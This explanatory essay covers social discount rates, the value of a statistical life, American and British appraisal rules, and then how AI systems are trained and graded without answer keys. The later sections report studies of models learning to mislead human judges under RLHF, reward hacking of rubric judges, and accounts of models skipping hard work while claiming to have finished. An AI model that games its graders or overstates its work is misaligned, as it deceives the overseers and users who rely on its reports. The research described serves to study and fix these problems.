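Growth is a question of fact, though people will learn the answer only when the period is over. Even a factual estimate can go wrong if nobody updates it. The British Treasury's figure of 2% was the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report by two economists for the Treasury, recommended 1.5%.

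Researchers can estimate η from how people save and insure themselves, or from how steeply governments tax the rich. But a person's willingness to move spending between years differs from a society's willingness to take from the rich and give to the poor, and somebody has to decide which should count. The Treasury had used 1 for discounting and 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people today. Freeman and Groom put the plausible British range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both.

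The choice of δ is mostly ethical. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Others think a generation may favour itself to some degree, as parents favour their own children. Surveys can measure how impatient people are about their own lives, but they can't establish whether people may impose that impatience on those not yet born. Freeman and Groom kept the Treasury's 0.5%, while noting that some views of welfare require a rate of zero and that good evidence on society's preferences is scarce.

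### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern concluded in a review for the British government that countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions quickly and deeply. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, favoured a slower start. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates.

| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
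|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4,700 |

The same harm counts for more than 50 times as much at Stern's rate. Agreeing on growth would not have closed the gap, because Stern's rate would still have been only 2.1% with growth of 2%. Stern's δ represented the risk that humanity would die out, set at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. So even a δ chosen to treat all generations equally can depend on a probability that nobody can check.

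Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what investments earn. A government that invested $4,700 at 5.5% would have $1 million in 100 years, so spending $249,000 now to prevent $1 million of harm then would waste money that could have made future people richer. This argument assumes that somebody makes the investment and that the proceeds reach the people harmed, which no government can guarantee for a century. Stern's defenders also reply that market rates reflect how living people treat their own money, and that future people do not trade in those markets.

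Stern's values have awkward implications too. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple model where savings earn a return i, a society should save a share (i − δ)/(ηi) of its income. With a return of 4% and Stern's values, that is 97.5%. Raising η to 2 would halve that share. The model leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any saving and so weakens the case for saving this much. Still, the result shows why some economists who accept a δ near zero want a higher η.

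### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The median recommendation for a long-term, risk-free rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule in making their recommendation.

Experts who agree on a 2% discount rate may still disagree about δ and future growth. One might set δ at zero and expect growth of 2%, while another sets δ at 1% and expects growth of 1%, both with η at 1. If growth stopped, the first expert's rate would fall to zero and the second's to 1%.

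For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom surveyed a range of interested people and organisations and again found support for a risk-free rate of about 2%. This is weaker confirmation than two separate surveys would normally provide, because the same two economists worked on both. Their own version of the Ramsey rule includes a deduction of half a point for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

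0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with the survey, foreign guidelines and the yield on inflation-linked British government bonds. They added 1 percentage point for risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. For projects that are most useful in bad times, such as preparations for a pandemic, they instead subtracted half a point and recommended 1.5%. At that rate, £1 million in 30 years is worth £640,000 today, compared with £412,000 at 3%.

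Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, $1 million in 100 years is worth either $370,000 or $7,600 today. The average is about $189,000, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. Over ten years, the same calculation gives 2.8%. The rate falls over longer periods because the 5% case contributes less and less to the average. Freeman and Groom used British data from 1830 to 2025 and estimated that uncertainty about growth should lower the yearly rate by 0.75 points at a horizon of 100 years.

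### The price of a small risk

Analysts put a price on preventing deaths by looking at what people accept for small risks. Suppose that 10,000 roofers each take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, in return for $1,000 more pay. On average one of them will die because of the extra risk, and together they receive $10 million. This is the value of a statistical life, the money people give up or accept for small changes in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death:

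$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The $10 million figure is a value for small risks spread over many people, not a sum that any roofer has accepted in exchange for dying, so it is relevant to a rule on air pollution but not to the rescue of a trapped miner.

Researchers have to know what the same roofers would have earned in a safer job. If $400 of the premium pays for skill, the risk accounts for only $600 and the value falls to $6 million. The estimate is also accurate only if the roofers know the risk. If they believe the extra risk is 1 in 5,000, their choice implies a value of $5 million, whatever the true risk is. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do, or have few alternatives. Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would pay for safety, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name.

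### Income, country and age

Poorer people usually pay less for safety because they have less to spend. If analysts valued lives in proportion to income, a factory filter that saved ten lives might pass a cost-benefit test in a rich district and fail it in a poor one. Supporters of varying the value by income say that a poor town forced to buy as much safety as a rich one would have less left for things its residents want more. This is a serious argument when the people protected pay for the protection, but it doesn't justify protecting poor people less when a factory's owners pay.

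The η in the Ramsey rule offers a partial remedy. Freeman and Groom recommend giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people. With η at 1.25, a benefit to someone with half another person's income gets 2.4 times the weight. If analysts price the poorer person's life at half as much, its weighted value is about 1.2 times the richer person's, rather than half.

Comparisons between countries cause the same dispute on a larger scale. In 1995, developing countries protested when a chapter for the United Nations' climate panel drew on estimates that valued a death in a rich country at about 15 times a death in a poor one. American agencies generally avoid the problem at home by using one figure for everyone, regardless of income.

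Age is harder to ignore, because preventing a young person's death saves more years of life than preventing an old person's. Suppose one programme would save ten people who each have eight years left, and another would save three people who each have 50 years left. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more life-years (150 compared with 80). In 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people in an alternative analysis of an air pollution plan. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it the next year.

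Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in full health. One objection is that extending a disabled person's life may then count for less. Another concerns discounting, because people can't save or trade health as they can money, as York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, points out. Since nobody can be healthier than full health, many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later, which is the opposite of impatience.

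The discount rate also affects the price of a life-year. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years remaining comes to $250,000 a year if every year counts equally, but about $433,000 for the present year if analysts discount later years at 3%. Counting life-years instead of lives therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about δ.

### American and British rules

American agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version requires them to show results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects what government bonds had paid after inflation, and the higher one what private investment had earned before tax. The 2023 version replaced the 3% rate with 2%. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article in the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*, explains that the 2023 version also replaced the 7% rate with a "shadow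 price of capital", which adjusts a project's effects on private investment directly instead of discounting all effects at a higher rate. The default rate in that version fell gradually for more distant effects, eventually reaching 1.1%.

The new version covered proposed rules from March 2024 and other final rules from January 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. President Trump had directed this in an executive order on deregulation at the end of January. For a final rule that would prevent $1 million of harm in 50 years, analysts could have valued the benefit at $372,000 in January. By March, they would have had to report the same benefit as both $228,000 and $34,000.

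Circular A-94 separately covers federal spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version of this circular too and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7%. OMB also publishes other rates each year for comparing costs, such as those of leasing and buying. These rates do not apply to regulations, according to OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*.

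Britain's equivalent is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which departments must follow for significant public spending and should also use for regulations. From 2003, its standard rate was 3.5%, which combined the Ramsey rule (0.5% + 1 × 2%) with 1% for catastrophic risk. In the latest version of that schedule, the rate fell to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. The Treasury updated the guidance on 28 October 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the government lowered the standard rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five more in part.

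Britain discounted health at a separate rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the ηg part of the rule is irrelevant to health. Freeman and Groom wanted to abolish this rate, convert health into money and use the ordinary rate. They noted that the results would hardly change if analysts let the monetary value of health rise by 2% a year, because discounting at 3.5% when the value grows at 2% is much like discounting a constant value at 1.5%. A ministry that appears to use an unusual rate may have put the same assumption in another part of the calculation.

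The official values of a life also differ. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. The EPA's long-standing default was $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million after inflation. In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Green Book valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £70,000.

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the change to the agency's analysis of a rule on gas turbines. Under President Biden, the agency had estimated that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and, Newsday reports, could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. If preventing one death is valued at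 $10 million, preventing 4,500 is worth $45 billion.

The EPA said in its defence that its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers health effects, and Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that it will resume putting a value on them once its models are good enough. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes these reasons and describes the earlier methods as peer-reviewed and decades old.

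The complaint about precision would justify publishing a range. Omitting the benefit has the same effect on the money total as valuing it at zero, which is also a precise figure and almost certainly a worse one. Officials can still give weight to health in the decision, as the agency says they do, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Cost-benefit analysis written by AI

Governments have begun to use language models to help make regulations. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to select federal rules for repeal. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Neither task requires a model to choose a discount rate, but major rules need a cost-benefit analysis, and officials who use a model to draft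 a rule may well use it for the analysis too.

If the official does not specify a discount rate, the model has to supply one, and its training text may be a poor guide to the current rules. British documents from before October 2026 contain more than 20 years of references to 3.5%, and American ones contain 2%, 3% and 7%, each correct for some purpose at some date. A model that used Britain's old rate of 3.5% would value a benefit of £100 million in 30 years at £35.6 million, instead of £41.2 million at the new rate of 3%. An official can catch this mistake by comparing the rate with the Green Book, and can check the arithmetic with a spreadsheet. Neither check shows whether 3% gives the right weight to people 30 years from now.

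To find out which discount rate a model applies when none is given, researchers could ask it whether a government should spend $100 million now for a single benefit in 50 years, and vary the size of the benefit. If its answer changes from no to yes at about $269 million, it is discounting at 2%. The change would come at about $438 million for a 3% rate and nearly $2.95 billion for 7%. Repeating the question for a railway and a flood barrier with the same risks would show whether the model applies the same rate to both. Asking for its preferred rate would be a weaker test, since the answer could be 2% even if the model's recommendations implied 7%.

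### A sea wall that passes at 3% and fails at 7%

Suppose the city's sea wall would cost $100 million now and last 50 years. Each year it would prevent an expected $2 million of damage and 0.3 deaths. If a prevented death is worth $10 million, the yearly benefit is $5 million. Discounted at 3%, fifty years of that benefit are worth $129 million, which is more than the wall costs, but at 7% they are worth only $69 million. An AI system could recommend for or against the wall without making an error in the calculation.

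The table shows the wall's benefits minus its costs, in millions of dollars, for three discount rates and three values of a life. The last column gives the value of a life at which benefits and costs are equal.

| Discount rate | Life at $5 million | Life at $10 million | Life at $15 million | Break-even value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +10 | +57 | +104 | $3.9 million |
| 3% | −10 | +29 | +67 | $6.3 million |
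| 7% | −52 | −31 | −10 | $17.5 million |

The council can learn much more from this sensitivity table than from a single total. At 2%, the wall's benefits exceed its costs at all three values of a life, so councillors who accept that rate don't need to settle their argument about the value. At 3%, they need to decide only whether preventing a death is worth at least $6.3 million, which is easier than naming an exact value. The reinstated Circular A-4 recommends a similar calculation when agencies cannot put a price on an important benefit. The EPA could have used one for fine particles. Its highest estimate was $77 of benefits for each dollar of costs, so the benefits could have been 98% smaller and still have covered the costs.

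Freeman and Groom nevertheless advised the Treasury to stop testing projects at different discount rates. They think a present value should express the government's single best judgement of social welfare, and that the Treasury should state one rate for any given delay and risk. They want officials to show the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. A single rate makes projects comparable and prevents a department from choosing the rate that favours its plans. But Freeman and Groom also say that long-term results are extremely sensitive to the rate and that nobody can estimate it without error, which is a reason to show readers how the results change with the rate. A council could use the official rate for its verdict and still report that the wall stops being worthwhile at about 4.4%.

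The analyst who makes the table also chooses which values it covers. If the table had shown only discount rates of 2% and 3%, and only values of $10 million or more for a life, the wall would have passed in every cell. Adding more inputs soon makes the table unreadable, since five inputs with three values each give 243 results. An AI system can calculate all 243 quickly, but if the wall passed in 70% of them, that would not mean it had a 70% chance of being worthwhile, because the analyst chose which cases to include.

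The break-even value also depends on the estimate of 0.3 deaths a year. If the wall prevented only half as many, the break-even value at a 3% discount rate would double to $12.6 million.

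## Training and grading AI where no answer key exists

An AI system's advice on the sea wall depends partly on how its developers trained it. Language models first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score a calculation of the wall's benefits by comparing it with the correct figure. But no figure shows whether advising the city to build the wall was right, so developers have to rely on somebody's judgement to score the advice.

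### Rewards from an answer key

Training on verifiable rewards starts with questions that have known answers. One might ask what $5 million a year for 50 years is worth today at a discount rate of 3%, to the nearest million dollars. The answer key contains $129 million. The model writes, say, 16 answers, and a program compares each one with the key:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the key, 0 if it does not

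Suppose four of the 16 answers match. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers scored 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. A common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization uses these differences to make answers like the four right ones more likely and answers like the others less likely. It then repeats this with thousands of other questions. If all 16 answers are wrong, there are no differences, and the model learns nothing from that question.

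Neither a confident tone nor agreement with the reader raises this reward. But the program checks only the final figure, so an answer in which two mistakes cancel out gets full marks. If a developer entered "yes" in the key for whether the city should build the wall, training would teach the model the developer's opinion.

### Rewards from approval

For questions without an answer key, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's attempts, because having people score them all would be too slow and expensive. In some systems, an AI judge chooses between the answers instead of people.

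*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in scores, which averages out over many judgements. Bias is a judge's preference for things other than quality, such as length, flattery or a statement in the answer that it meets every requirement. Bias that judges share doesn't average out. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by reward hacking, which here means exploiting the bias.

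Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and judges approve all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70%. Developers could raise that to 85% by training the model to answer 70% of questions correctly. But approval would also reach 85% if accuracy stayed at 40% and the wrong answers became convincing enough for judges to approve three-quarters of them. The approval rate doesn't show whether the model became more accurate or its wrong answers became more convincing.

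If judges cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, only the second route remains. Suppose the mayor asks how many robberies the extra patrols prevented. One answer is that nobody can tell from the city's records, and another is a fluent, confident claim that the patrols prevented 400. If judges prefer the second answer, training will produce more answers like it. If most judges already believe that patrols work, training will also reward answers that match that belief.

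### An experiment on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real judges. They used tasks with known answers so they could count the judges' mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and judges with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

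For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available, to imitate the judges' habit of running a few simple tests. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. The last two columns of the table count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

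| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges were less accurate than chance after the model was trained. It invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests.

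Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all. After the researchers corrected these faults in one of the two passage set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

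The criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to supply the relevant facts. But the faulty version resembles training on questions with no answer key, because neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to answer. Even then, training may not always produce misleading answers. When the three researchers restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and did not fall as the reward rose.

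### Rubrics

Developers can make judging easier by replacing "Is this a good answer?" with a rubric, a list of smaller points to grade. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method, a model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

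A rubric for the sea wall, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights, might be:

- essential (1.0): gives the discount rate and explains the choice;
- essential (1.0): states the value placed on a prevented death;
- important (0.7): shows how the result changes at another rate;
- pitfall (0.9): avoids counting any benefit twice;
- optional (0.3): includes a short summary.

An answer that meets every criterion except the third gets 3.2/3.9, or 0.82. But an answer that assumes the wall will prevent three deaths a year instead of 0.3 could get full marks, because no criterion covers that number.

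Training on rubrics improved medical answers. On a set of health conversations graded by criteria that doctors wrote, a model trained on a judge's single rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, while one trained on rubrics scored 35.9%. A model trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%, about the same as one trained on a judge's single rating of each response against a reference answer (31.7%). Doctors can often supply a good reference answer, but a reference answer on whether to build the wall would reflect its author's view of how much the future matters.

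*Rubrics as Rewards* used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as its training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a team that included Gunjal tested how far such a judge can be trusted. At regular intervals during training, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share of these marks that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

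Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, hinted at a point without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the specific claim. In the sea wall rubric, for example, a judge might award the first point to an answer that gives a discount rate but does not explain it.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. The strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they graded overall quality without it. The trained answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because most criteria rewarded answers for including something, which encourages longer answers with more claims. The panel could be wrong too, although its members agreed with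 human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model cannot keep exploiting the same criteria, and found that removing 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which training on a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than training on either alone. For the sea wall, a program could check the arithmetic while a model judge graded the explanation.

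Developers can also have a second AI system check the first. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls this approach circular when checking is almost as hard as solving. To verify a translation properly, for instance, the checker has to translate the passage again, and it may make the same mistakes. A second model is more useful for finding a contradiction or a missing source, because it can do that without solving the whole problem.

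### Judging by persuasion

When no one can check an answer, people may have to go by which adviser makes the better case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

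The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

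The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners had almost no ability to notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader had made things up.

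If these results carry over to training, rewarding an AI system for changing people's minds would encourage it to make more claims, whether or not they were true. Similarly, a city council hearing two AI advisers argue might side with the one that made more claims. But the listeners in these experiments were survey participants asked to have a conversation, not to find errors. Judges with more time and access to sources might catch more errors.

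A rating given straight after a conversation is a poor guide even to what the same person will think later. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether AI will stay weaker on such questions

Some researchers expect AI systems to remain worse at work that is hard to check. Wei's conditions for verifiability imply this, since slow and disputed feedback makes a poor training signal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped difficult parts, reported that they had finished and played down what was missing. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions,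 they usually admitted that they had not. Other AI systems that reviewed the work found many of the faults, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them.

Greenblatt mainly blames training that rewards work for looking successful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues more generally that training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart, and that apparent success usually takes less work.

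These observations come mostly from one person, who deliberately gave the models tasks near the limit of their abilities. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of skill rather than a habit of overselling. Another commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviours for the next model, Opus 4.7. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work.

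Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, is more optimistic. Gooen points out that human strategists rarely get clear feedback either, and that many of the most trusted analysts work from public information, which AI systems can also read. Models have become good at parts of programming that are hard to check, which suggests some skill carries over from the parts that tests can grade. Gooen accepts that people may still be better at hard-to-check work for now.

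People also lack feedback on these questions, so AI is not at a special disadvantage, but both may be bad at answering them. A strategist who has given advice for 30 years without anyone checking it may be no better than a beginner. A commenter on Greenblatt's post observes that people also win promotion by looking competent, and suggests that developers may find this fault easier to correct in an AI system than managers would in an organisation. That is plausible only if the developers can detect the fault.

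The argument that skill carries over is easier to test. Researchers could train models only on checkable tasks and see whether their strategy memos also improve. Some memos will be easier to judge after six months, once their predictions have come true or failed. For the others, one group of experts could grade each memo in ten minutes while another spends two days looking for errors, with neither group told which model wrote it. Suppose quick approval rises from 60% for an old model to 80% for a new one. If approval after two days rises only from 50% to 52%, the new model has mostly become better at looking right, as Greenblatt fears. If it rises from 50% to 70%, that would favour Gooen's view, unless the two-day experts share a mistake that more time would not reveal.

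## Checks that need no outcome: peer agreement and consistency

When nobody can observe the right answer to a question, people can still check whether several advisers agree, or whether one adviser's answers are consistent with one another. Researchers have turned both checks into scores that an organiser can calculate as soon as the answers arrive.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser grades forecasters by how close they come to the median forecast of a separate, skilled group. Karger and colleagues proposed it for questions such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. They hoped that if forecasters expected the other group to be accurate, their best strategy would be to look for the truth.

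They used a simple example to show how this could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie each have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. If they all give the same number, even zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium.

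Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy options by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone expects serious work to produce the same figure. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

These assumptions do not make 500 million correct. In the mathematical version of the argument, each forecaster's information equals the true value plus an independent error that shrinks with effort, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average. But if all the evidence anyone could find were 200 million too high, the forecasters would agree just as closely and win the same prizes, and working harder would bring them closer to the wrong number.

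Karger and colleagues list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest, careful answers:

- they expect the other group to be biased, and copy the bias;
- they know something that the other group probably doesn't, and leave it out;
- they do as little work as they can;
- they arrange their answers with a friend in the other group.

The suggested remedies include choosing forecasters with strong records, rewarding good explanations and keeping the groups anonymous. Large teams should reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this assumes that they search independently, and people who rely on the same few newspapers could easily all miss it.

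### Testing it on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided them into three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. One group competed to come closest to the actual outcomes, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were chosen at random.

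The table gives the median scores, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average error, so lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error. Participants gave a central estimate for each quantity and four other values to show their uncertainty.

| Group | Central estimates only | All five values |
|---|---|---|
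| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes on the central estimates, and both groups did better than the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the researchers counted all five values, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

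The researchers could measure accuracy only because all ten questions had answers by July, so the study is weaker evidence about questions that have none. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, and the researchers told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, adds that the participants were predicting the forecasts of people much better at forecasting than they were. Two groups of equals might behave differently, and skilled forecasters may be better at colluding. The study shows that an expert panel can replace the outcome as a target for ordinary forecasters, but not what would keep the panel accurate if its own forecasts could never be scored.

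### Ranking Covid-19 policies

Karger and colleagues also used the method on a question without an answer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 options (11 single policies and two packages). Each forecaster's prize depended on how close they came to the other team's median.

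The forecasters expected the largest benefit, about 48,000 fewer deaths in 2020, from combining a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone. Among single policies, they expected the stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths (27,500), followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people (22,250) and the mask mandate (20,750). Closing schools ranked in the middle (15,000), and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people ranked near the bottom (7,500). A $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last because they expected it to have no effect that year.

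The teams ranked the options similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had not communicated. Karger and colleagues then compared the ranking with later research. Some results matched the ranking. A study of European regions found that restricting only large gatherings did little, and other studies found weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had ranked low. But several studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked better than other measures, although the forecasters had ranked a stay-at-home order first. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version was stricter than most real orders. That may be true, but definitions also differed in the cases where the results matched. The later studies can't settle whether the ranking was correct either, because they mostly compared places that had chosen their own policies.

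People could check two of the forecasters' predictions. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 if policy took its ordinary course, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. The two teams had agreed about the effects of policies even more closely for 2021 than for 2020, with a correlation of 0.85, so nobody could have told from their agreement that the forecasts behind those effects were far too low. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the estimates of lives saved are probably wrong, because a policy can prevent more deaths in a worse epidemic.

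In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%. As reasons, seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate, and four said they had expected the other team to be biased. The gaming was modest, but these forecasters were chosen for their skill and seriousness. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the same method for risks to humanity's survival, where an error shared by both groups would be even harder to notice.

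### Peer prediction and truth serums

Economists and computer scientists have designed other ways to pay for answers that nobody can verify. In the simplest, people earn money when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises it as an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Matching therefore rewards people for guessing the common answer and discourages them from using knowledge that others lack.

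Peer prediction tries to correct this by treating each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer. Suppose a city asks several criminologists whether its extra patrols reduced robberies. They all start out thinking yes and no equally likely. Each has an 80% chance of concluding from the records that the patrols worked if they did, and a 30% chance if they did not. Someone who concludes that they worked should then expect a colleague to say yes with 66.4% probability, and someone who concludes that they did not should expect 41.1%. The organiser converts each answer into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier score, where lower is better, against the answer of a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleagues are honest, a criminologist who believes the patrols worked does better by saying yes, with an expected score of 0.22, than by saying no, with an expected score of 0.29.

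The organiser has to know all those starting probabilities, which is rarely realistic. A worse problem is that the criminologists can do better if they all say yes whatever they believe. Each then gets a score of (1 − 0.664)², or 0.11, compared with an average of 0.23 if everybody is honest. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people recruited online played a simple game of this kind. They soon began to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy, because it displayed the possible earnings and lasted many rounds. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

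The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than the group predicted. An answer's score is

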